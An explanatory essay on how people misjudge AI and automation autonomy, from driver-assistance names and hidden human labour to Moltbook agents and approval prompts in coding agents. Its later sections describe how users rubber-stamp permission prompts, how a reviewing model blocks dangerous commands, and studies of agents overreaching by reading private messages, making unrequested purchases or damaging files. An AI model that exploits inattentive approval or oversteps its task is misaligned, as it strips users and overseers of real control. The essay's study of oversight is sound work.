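Mueller and colleagues could not determine whether hands-free design makes people think a system is more capable. It is the obvious explanation for what drivers expect of Super Cruise, since they can let go of the wheel for long stretches and see the car steer itself every day. Mueller and colleagues also point to differences in how the systems respond to steering. ProPILOT Assist keeps helping while the driver steers within the lane, which may remind drivers that they are still responsible for driving.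 Autopilot turns off lane centring once the driver steers with more than slight force, and Super Cruise pauses it until the driver stops steering.

Advertising could have had the same effect as design. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes television commercials in which Super Cruise drivers patted their laps and clapped along to a song. Owners had probably seen far more such advertising than the people who heard only a system's name over the telephone.

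The owners also differed. Men made up 68% of the Super Cruise group and 71% of the Autopilot group, but only 52% of the ProPILOT Assist group, so sex could account for some of the gap. Age is a less likely explanation, because Super Cruise users were the oldest group, with 61% aged 55 or over, and Autopilot users the youngest, yet both were far more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist users. The survey method also varied, with 90% of Super Cruise users answering by telephone and two-thirds of Autopilot users answering online. Mueller and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of the drivers from those of the systems with their data.

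Experience can also lead users to misjudge a system's autonomy, even when its name is modest. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial of a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a level 2 system. Later in the trial, drivers using the system were more likely to take their hands and eyes off the task than when they drove manually, despite the word "Assist" in its name. Surprises don't reliably make users cautious either. In the owner survey, 48% of Autopilot users said the car had done something unexpected that forced them to intervene, about twice the share in the other groups, but 42% were still comfortable without supervising. The survey also left out owners who never or almost never used their system, some of whom may have stopped because it surprised them.

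A controlled experiment avoids the differences between owners. In the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Singer and Jenness trained 90 drivers who had never driven a car with a level 2 system. Under fictitious names, half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised its capabilities and convenience, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups then drove the same Cadillac with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a motorway.

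The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the system could detect a construction worker standing in the road, although both sets of materials said it could not. While driving, they kept their hands off the wheel and feet away from the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly switched off. Many of the differences in belief persisted after the drive, and some grew.

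This is good evidence that a first impression can last beyond the first drive. But the emphasis of the training changed along with the name, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the name alone. Together with the two surveys, this result suggests that names matter most before people have other information, and that description, design and experience can then reinforce or outweigh them. To measure how long a name's own effect lasts, researchers would have to give two groups the same car under different names, with identical instructions, and follow both for months.

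### Autonowashing

Liza Dixon, who researches how people interact with automated vehicles, coined the term "autonowashing" for marketing that makes a system seem more autonomous than it is. She modelled it on "greenwashing", in which a company exaggerates its environmental record. Her definition, as quoted by Gizmodo Australia, covers the gap between how media and marketing present vehicle automation and what the technology can do, including how much human supervision it needs.

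In an interview for TNW's *Autonowashing and the dangers of putting too much trust in 'self-driving' cars* (2020), Dixon gave a 2016 Mercedes-Benz campaign as an example. Mercedes asked in the advertisement whether the world was ready for "a vehicle that can drive itself" and presented the new E-Class as the answer. Consumers complained that it was misleading, the US Federal Trade Commission got involved, and Mercedes withdrew the campaign. Dixon argues that journalists and the public pick up manufacturers' language and spread the confusion. She wants manufacturers to adopt common, clear terms, and to monitor drivers properly in case clear terms aren't enough.

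Marketing can create false expectations without making a false statement, although the comparison with greenwashing suggests deceit. Neither version of the AAA Foundation's training contained false information or left out important safety information, but the AutonoDrive group still came away with more false beliefs. Checking each statement in an advertisement for accuracy would miss this problem. Outright deception also occurs, and some companies have faced fraud cases for crediting software with work that hidden employees did.

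### Legal limits in late 2026

Regulators have tried two approaches: judging a particular company's advertising, and reserving certain words in advance.

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla answered that the DMV had known about the names for years and was violating the company's right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

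An administrative law judge sided with the California DMV, ruling that Tesla's product names followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). The DMV announced on December 16, 2025 that it had adopted the judge's findings (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

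In February, California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had complied and stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state, so the DMV did not suspend its licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Konnath's *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (2026) reported that Tesla had also asked a Los Angeles court to vacate the order. According to EVMagz, Tesla argues in part that the DMV never proved that consumers believed the cars could operate without human supervision. The 2019 survey alone could not prove that about buyers, for the reason Tesla gave at the time.

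In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Tesla customers in California bring class actions over the company's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court did so because there was no proof that every class member had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not decide whether the statement was misleading. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

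In Great Britain, section 78 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government reserve words for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving. A business that uses a reserved word to promote or supply any other road vehicle can commit an offence. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles (Marketing Restrictions) Regulations 2026* (2026) list eight terms: "automated", "automated driving", "autonomous", "autonomous driving", "drive autonomously", "drive itself", "driverless" and "self-driving". The government published the regulations in July 2026, but they take effect on January 7, 2027, according to Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026). Until then, advertisers face only the general consumer law against misleading practices.

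With a fixed list of terms, regulators don't have to prove what each advertisement made people believe, but companies can choose words that are not on the list. The eight listed terms do not include "Autopilot", the most misleading name in the IIHS survey. Other terms can still fall under section 79 of the Act, which creates a general offence of causing confusion. Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* gives "robotaxi" and "AI driver" as examples of such terms.

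In April 2025, China's industry ministry also told carmakers' representatives at a meeting not to use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance. Reuters based its report, *China bans 'smart' and 'autonomous' driving terms from vehicle ads* (2025), on a transcript of the meeting that one attendee confirmed. In its own short statement, the ministry said only that it had clarified its requirements for vehicle software updates.

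### "Agent", "copilot" and "autonomous"

These vehicle rules do not cover office software, whose makers use similar words. In everyday English an agent acts on someone else's behalf, as an estate agent does, so calling software an "agent" suggests that a person can hand it a job, but gives little indication of which decisions will come back to them. "Copilot" suggests a helper beside someone who stays in charge. "Autonomous" can suggest either unsupervised work or self-government.

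Product names do not follow these meanings consistently. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Microsoft Copilot is at level 1 and GitHub Copilot Agent is at level 3. Someone who learned what "copilot" means from the first product and expected the same of the second would underestimate the second's autonomy by two levels.

In the experiments with Corion, the effects stayed about the same in the version without the words "autonomy" and "sentience", so descriptions of behaviour were evidently enough to produce them. This fits the idea that names matter most when people know little else about a system, although Pauketat and colleagues did not test product names or give the same description with different labels.

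Judging from the driving studies, names and one-sided descriptions probably also change what newcomers expect of AI agents. The percentages and the ranking of causes do not apply to agents, because drivers answered questions about one task with one clear duty, watching the road, while an agent's user has to know which of many actions it will take without asking. A driver also sees within seconds that a car has drifted out of its lane, but an agent's mistake may go unnoticed for days, so experience may be slower to correct the expectations that a misleading name creates.

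The driving surveys also mainly measured overestimation. They did not test whether a name such as "Assist" makes people think a system does less than it does. This leaves a gap in the evidence for software, whose users can overestimate or underestimate a system.

A car's level 2 feature stays at level 2, so its maker can choose a name that fits, but an operator can change an agent's autonomy in the settings and keep the name. The research agent that Ines and Tom used would probably have the same name in both configurations, so a name that suited the level 4 version would mislead people using the level 2 version.

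## When people do work that is credited to the AI

Customers can still watch a product with a misleading name at work, but hidden human work is harder to detect because it changes what they see. When a shopping app reports that it has bought a pair of shoes, the customer cannot tell from the receipt whether software placed the order, a person placed it, or a person corrected the software halfway through. If the company says that AI does everything, a successful purchase seems to confirm the claim.

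A customer who credits the software with a hidden worker's purchase overestimates its autonomy, because any person's involvement counts, not only the user's.

### Nate, Presto and Just Walk Out

Nate, a shopping app, promised that customers could check out on any retail website with a single tap, and that AI would select the size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the purchase. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the company's founder and former chief executive, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025) alleges that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent" while Nate claimed to automate purchases with AI. Hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre allegedly completed the orders by hand.

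Most of Nate's employees could not have corrected a customer's mistake about how much was automated. The company had a dashboard that showed the automation rate, but prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. Investors could try the app, but *Evolution of AI Washing Enforcement*, by Cohen, Pérez Klein and DeNault, describes an allegation that Saniger told the contractors to prioritize test purchases by potential investors. If so, testing the app would have made an investor more confident in the software, because the order would have gone through quickly.

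Morris (2025), in *A tech CEO has been charged with fraud*, notes that The Information had reported Nate's use of human labour in 2022. After press reports, Saniger allegedly told investors that the workers were only "human-in-the-loop" contractors who labelled data, checked payment risks and handled unusual cases. Many honest companies use people in this way, so investors can learn little from the phrase unless they also know what share of orders those people complete.

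Saniger pleaded not guilty. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a trial or verdict, so the charges against him remain allegations.

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that off-site workers were helping with almost three-quarters of the orders. In January 2025 the company settled with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, without admitting or denying the agency's findings. Cohen and colleagues, whose law firm represented Presto, write that the company had told investors the technology was "fully automated" without disclosing that it needed people to complete orders. The SEC imposed no financial penalty.

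The Presto figure counts the orders that people helped with, so it does not show that people did three-quarters of the work. A worker who corrects "no onions" and a worker who takes a whole order each add one to the count. To estimate the system's autonomy, a customer would also need to know what the help consisted of.

Amazon's Just Walk Out uses cameras and sensors to let shoppers leave a shop without stopping at a till. The Information reported in 2024 that people, many of them in India, had needed to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon denied that reviewers watched shoppers live, and said that the workers mainly labelled images to improve the system and confirmed purchases only in the small minority of visits where the software was unsure. The two accounts imply very different levels of autonomy, because labelling old footage helps to train a model but plays no part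 in the current sale. There is no public record of individual sales that would settle the disagreement.

Nobody can estimate how common hidden human work is from these cases, because the cases became known only after journalists or regulators investigated. They do show that a product can hide this work when customers don't have to wait and watch for the result. A Nate customer could press "buy" and put the phone away, so a delay of several minutes would not have exposed the contractor.

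### Builder.ai and the opposite mistake

People who have heard of such cases can credit software with too little. When the startup Builder.ai went bankrupt in 2025, Mashable, Business Standard and other outlets reported that its AI, Natasha, was really a group of engineers in India, usually put at 700. Orosz (2025), in *The Pulse #137*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, corrected his earlier report of this claim after talking to former employees.

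Orosz's sources told him that about 15 engineers at Builder.ai had built a working code generator on top of commercial language models, including Claude. It planned a task, wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it for review only if the tests passed. Separately, Builder.ai used between 500 and 1,000 developers from outsourcing firms to build apps for its clients. Orosz thinks these developers are the likely origin of the "700" in the viral claim. He reports that the Financial Times traced the claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast.

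The post was right that hundreds of people wrote code for Builder.ai's clients, but wrong that they were pretending to be Natasha. In 2021 the company had openly advertised that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks". Readers who believed the post thought a person wrote every answer, and so underestimated the code generator's autonomy.

The former employees had a reason to defend the product, since they feared that the story would damage their careers. But Orosz also argues, without relying on their word, that a person needs perhaps 10 to 30 minutes to write what a customer expects from an AI almost at once, and that by 2024 anyone doing this job secretly would have used a language model to keep up. His reporting doesn't establish how much of each client's app Natasha wrote, so a client who thought that AI had built nearly all of it may still have overestimated the software.

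Builder.ai was separately accused of misleading investors about its revenue. Evidence of that probably made it easier to believe the claim that people were doing work the company credited to its AI.

### Remote help for driverless taxis and home robots

People also help operate driverless taxis, and the companies say so. How much this reduces the car's autonomy depends on what those people do. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a person gives a driverless vehicle information or advice so that it can continue its trip, from remote driving, in which the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

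In a 2024 blog post, Waymo described a system it calls fleet response. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as cones that may or may not close a lane, it can send a question to a human agent, who looks at the camera images and answers or suggests a path. Waymo says the car remains in control throughout and does not rely solely on the answer. Cruise, a former rival, disclosed in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time on average in complex city driving.

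A passenger who hears that people in an office help self-driving cars may conclude that someone is driving by video link, which underestimates the autonomy of a car that only receives advice. A passenger who thinks that nobody is ever involved overestimates it. A car that sometimes needs human advice is somewhat less autonomous than one that never does, although both do all their own driving.

People can control home robots much more directly. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot Neo, tells customers that they can schedule one of its employees to guide the robot through a chore it doesn't know by controlling its movements remotely. A visitor who saw Neo fold one towel by itself and the next under remote control might not notice the difference.

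These descriptions come from the companies themselves. Outsiders could check them if the companies published how often people step in, for how long, and whether they advise or take control. The same figures would be useful for an AI agent that passes difficult customer enquiries to staff.

### Measuring human influence on Moltbook

Nate's investigators could look at a dashboard for evidence of human involvement, but outsiders have had to infer it from public posts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness, writing manifestos against humanity and founding a religion called Crustafarianism. Many observers took this as a sign of what AI agents do when left alone.

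There were early reasons to doubt that Moltbook's agents were acting on their own. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Journalists at 404 Media found that an exposed database let people post as any agent. Li tried to estimate which agents were autonomous using only the times of their posts.

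The method relies on how the agents are scheduled. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework with a scheduler called the heartbeat. At each heartbeat, the agent reads a checklist, looks at the site, may write a post or comment, and then stops until the next one. Moltbook's instructions originally set an interval of at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left to this routine would post at fairly even intervals, while a person who told it to post each time they had an idea would make the intervals uneven.

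The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

Suppose an account posts five times, at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours, and the intervals differ from it by 0, 0, 1 and −1. The squares of these differences average 0.5, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of about 0.71 hours. Dividing by the mean gives a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18, which is very regular. Another account posts at intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 15 hours. Its mean is also 4 hours, but its standard deviation is about 6.36 hours and its CoV is about 1.59. The two accounts post equally often, but only the second looks as if someone prompted it in bursts.

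Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced and those in between as ambiguous. Of the 55,932 accounts in the data, 9,838 (18%) had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Among these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% ambiguous.

The thresholds are conventions, and small accounts can cross them easily. Li doesn't state which of the two common standard deviation formulas the study used. The one above divides the sum of the squared differences by the number of intervals, while the other divides it by one less than that number. For an account with only four intervals, switching from the first formula to the second can raise the CoV from 0.45 to 0.52, which changes the account's label from "autonomous" to ambiguous.

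Li also searched for the first appearance of six themes that had gone viral, but could classify the accounts that started only four of them. None of the four was clearly autonomous. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing, and the first anti-human post came from an ambiguous one, with a CoV of 0.88. The other two themes were a supposed secret language and the habit of referring to "my human".

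Li still counted the anti-human theme as probably human-seeded, because its share of posts fell to about a seventh after the site had been offline. But the share for the "my human" theme also fell, to about a quarter, and Li attributed that theme to Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A theme that fell after the outage could evidently have had either origin.

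### The shutdown as a check

Li had no list of accounts known to be autonomous or human-run, so the main check on the method was a shutdown that Li says lasted 44 hours. Moltbook went offline after a security breach and reset every agent's login credentials. When it restarted on February 3, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and Li expected agents with attentive owners to return first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

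The comparison has several faults, so its support is weaker than it looks. The 36.9% does not match the study's main figure of 54.8% for irregular accounts, and Li does not explain the difference. Elsewhere, Li reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% between February 3 and 6, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents needing no manual reconnection and resuming before the human operators. That contradicts both the account of the reset and the claim that human-influenced agents came back first.

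The dates are also uncertain. Li's stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart, but another passage in the study says the site went down a day later, on February 1, which would make the gap 44 hours. Either way, there should have been no activity on February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments from four very active accounts that day. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026), a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, quotes a post from the same date, and *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in activity around then.

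A more basic problem is that the outage makes timing irregular. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one 44-hour gap while the site is down would have a CoV of 1.44, well inside Li's human-influenced range. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't describe removing the outage gap. Agents that had posted before the shutdown and returned promptly would therefore tend to look human-influenced whether or not they were, which could produce some or all of the 87.7%.

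Even without these faults, the check would identify owners who noticed the outage quickly. An attentive owner may reconnect an agent within an hour and then let it write everything itself.

### What timing cannot show

Moltbook also changed the heartbeat from every four hours to every 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's observation period. Zerhoudi and colleagues found the change by comparing archived copies of the site's instruction files. An agent that obeyed the instructions perfectly would have become irregular by Li's measure. The invented accounts below show errors in both directions.

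| Account | Who writes the posts | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts every 4 hours, with one 44-hour outage after twenty intervals | Agent | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| Four intervals of 4 hours, then sixteen of 30 minutes after the rule change | Agent | 1.17 | Human-influenced |
| A script publishes a person's texts every 4 hours | Person | 0 | Autonomous |

Real agents have irregular timing for many other reasons. Lewis points out that an agent may wake early because someone mentioned it, retry after the site refuses a request, or stop when its owner closes a laptop or runs out of paid usage. It can also wake on schedule and post nothing. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports running agents on Moltbook every 20 minutes and restarting them by hand when sessions hit technical limits, sometimes at a different frequency.

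Zerhoudi and colleagues applied the same statistic to the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their 40-day study. They classed 99 as irregular, even though the agents were clearly automated. Half of the most active agent's 58,995 actions came within 0.012 seconds of the one before. This shows that software can be highly irregular, for example by acting in rapid bursts and then waiting. The analysis does not directly test Li's results, because it combines posts with comments, which Li left out on the grounds that agents write them in reaction to others.

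One of Li's own cases may illustrate the problem. The first post on the consciousness theme discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and Li considered it consistent with "careful human composition". The description fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent named Dominus. Lewis examined Dominus's timestamps and found that on the night of January 28 it published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If this is the same post, the account that Li considered human-influenced was running automatically for at least part of that night. Its owner could still have told it what to write about.

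Regular timing is equally poor evidence of who supplied the ideas. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, selected Moltbook agents that ran on a regular schedule and interviewed the owners of 11 of them. All 11 had given their agents guidance or source material. Some also revised this material when the output became repetitive, which would not show in the timing of the posts.

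People can also direct automated work on a large scale. Li found that four accounts produced 32.4% of all comments in the first part of the study, almost entirely on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between comments was 12 seconds, which Li took as a sign of scripts under human control. Although nobody typed those comments, someone almost certainly decided to flood the site with them.

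Li compared the timing classes with two other possible signs of human influence. These were the content of posts (such as advertising or phrases that reported a finished task) and the owner's profile on X (such as whether the account had any followers). Neither was significantly associated with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

Li introduced these comparisons to validate the timing measure, then interpreted the null results as a sign that each measure captures a different aspect of human influence. That is possible, since an owner can have an agent advertise something every four hours. But the results would look the same if timing had little to do with human influence, and Li acknowledges that the study had no verified examples to decide between the two explanations. A researcher could create such examples by running a hundred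 agents and prompting half by hand, then check how many the method classifies correctly.

The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of classifiable accounts that posted at irregular times. People surely prompted some of these accounts, but the study cannot show how many.

### Spontaneous society or human performance?

In *Agents in the Wild*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Yunbei Zhang and colleagues studied 27,269 agents on the same platform over nine days. They concluded that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies, tribal identities and organised religion within three to five days. Li, by contrast, concluded that a person probably started the religion.

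In all of these studies, the agents barely interacted. Zhang and colleagues report a reciprocity of 4.1%, meaning that few agents that addressed another ever got a response, and they classed 88.8% of comments as shallow. Using different samples of the site, Li reports a reciprocity of 1.09%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues report 3.3%. A visitor who saw thousands of agents discussing a shared faith would have overestimated how much of a society they formed, no matter who wrote the founding text.

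The disagreement is about the word "spontaneously", and distinguishing an idea's source from its spread resolves part of it. Lewis traced the use of *isnād*, the Islamic practice of authenticating a saying through its chain of narrators. AI-Noon, an agent that served a Muslim household and whose configuration included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders, brought the idea to Moltbook as a model for verifying information. Another agent, eudaemon_0, then applied it to software security. Other agents went on to use the term in more than 4,600 posts and comments, over two-thirds of which credited neither AI-Noon nor eudaemon_0.

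eudaemon_0 sometimes published two comments of more than 500 characters within thousandths of a second, so no person was typing them. The religious vocabulary nevertheless probably reached the site through choices that a household had made about its assistant. Someone who says that agents spread the idea by themselves and someone who says that it had a human source can both be right.

The site's operators also influenced the agents. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote its heartbeat instructions to tell agents not to post just because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Nobody had prompted the agents individually, and nobody could have learned from the timing of one agent's posts that thousands were following a new rule.

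Because people write the files that Moltbook agents follow, *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that the agents are "not fully autonomous" and resemble programmable personas. This is true if autonomy means self-government, but an agent that follows its owner's file unattended for a week has high operational autonomy during that time. Newspaper readers who imagined agents inventing a religion from nothing overestimated their self-government. After hearing that Moltbook was "fake", some readers concluded that people had typed everything, which underestimated how much the agents did unattended.

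Neither study could establish who started Crustafarianism, because neither had the private instructions its founding agent received before the post. A company that runs its own agents can keep every instruction alongside the action log and check whether a person asked for a particular action, so it doesn't have to guess from the timing.

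## How approval prompts hide how independently an agent works

An action log can show that a person approved everything an agent did without showing that anyone supervised it. Suppose a coding agent asks forty times in an afternoon whether it may run a command, and its user clicks "approve" each time without reading. The log now contains forty human approvals, but the agent chose every command and the user would have approved a harmful one, so the agent worked about as independently as it would have with the prompts turned off.

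When an agent needs approval, its settings permit it less autonomy, because it can't act until somebody answers the prompt. But the prompts reduce the autonomy it exercises only if that person might refuse. A user who spent the afternoon approving prompts may feel closely involved and underestimate how much the agent did alone. A manager who required the prompts as a safeguard can make the same mistake.

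### What a 97% approval rate means

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high means many users approve by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them, because most requests are probably harmless. Suppose a user ought to refuse 2 of every 100 requests. Someone who read them all and judged perfectly would approve 98%, and someone who read nothing would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether each person refused the two bad requests.

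Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user might object to a plan's whole approach but has little reason to reject a command that lists the files in a folder.

Many users have also set Claude to ask less often. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, since a Python script can do almost anything the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts bypassed. Someone who wrote a rule allowing commands months ago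 and forgot it may still believe that Claude asks first.

### What people do with a dangerous request

To see how people respond to bad permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

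Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. That model blocked 937 of the commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the model missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked to 943.

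Fatigue explains less of this failure than the fall from 17% to 5% suggests. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command. They may have brought the habit of approving from other work, or read the command and not recognised the danger. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomised the position of the dangerous prompt. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, part of the fall is due to differences between testers rather than fatigue.

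The testers had less to lose than most developers because they worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. A developer connected to a live customer database might read more carefully. But being evaluated probably made the testers more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a rough guide to ordinary use, and it comes from a company that was justifying a change to its product.

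Anthropic's evidence from real use is consistent with this. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

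People without a software background did far better in a different experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 of them to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions involving email, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these. They also approved most of the necessary actions, so their overall approval rate works out to about 73%.

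Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the money or data involved, and the study took about 11 minutes. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Claude Code's users see technical commands for hours, and presumably nearly all of them are routine. Yan's result shows that approval prompts can work in a short session with clear descriptions. It is also the evidence here that comes closest to everyday use of office and household agents, although no real money or messages were at stake.

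Yan's participants were poor judges of their own control, however. In one version of the study, they wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but when the assistant then asked about an action that went beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than participants who were asked to approve every action, yet participants in every version reported having a lot of control. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the size of that gap is less certain than the finding that people who chose to be asked usually approved the overreach.

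### Why approval becomes automatic

A person who reviews every request has to find very few bad ones among many good ones. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the agent can affect. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them and rejected seven, so a person doing the same job would have had to catch roughly one request in a hundred.

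More approval prompts can make supervision worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two settings for the same agent, one that asks its user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. The user asked five times reads each request. The second setting looks stricter, but by the three-hundredth routine approval its user is tired and lets a malicious action through.

Reading a prompt doesn't help much if it leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the actions ran under automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases in both groups. One prompt asked to run a script called setup.py. The request looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. *When a Permitted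 Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the broader point that the information a person needs to judge an action may not be in the action at all. For example, sending a file to a colleague can be harmless or serious depending on what the agent copied into it ten steps earlier.

People who review an agent's output carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running destructive commands or reading secret files, without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from 67% among the rest. Code review can't make up for this, because deleting a database or exposing a password may leave no trace in the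 code. Developers who said they gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review.

Developers' accounts of how they handle approval prompts are more flattering than the results of the experiment with Anthropic's testers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 107 practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The practitioners were not the people Anthropic tested, so the two studies do not prove that anyone misreported. But a developer's statement that they read the prompts is weak evidence that they would catch a bad request.

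### What Anthropic found in real sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed record of how people supervise an agent in ordinary use. It draws on millions of interactions in Claude Code and through the public API that other companies use to build agents on Claude.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in one turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Someone who hears that Claude's autonomous work "nearly doubled" in length could easily assume,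 wrongly, that the typical turn did too.

More experienced users gave Claude more freedom and also interrupted it more.

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

These curves cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start, so part of the increase could reflect who kept using the product rather than what they learned from experience. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, and some newer users may not have found the setting to change that yet.

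Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of almost a million tool calls made through its API on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command. A low score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant it seemed to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Automated checks on whether a system was running properly averaged 8.0, trading cryptocurrency for profit 7.7, and retrieving patient records for someone who had asked for them 3.2.

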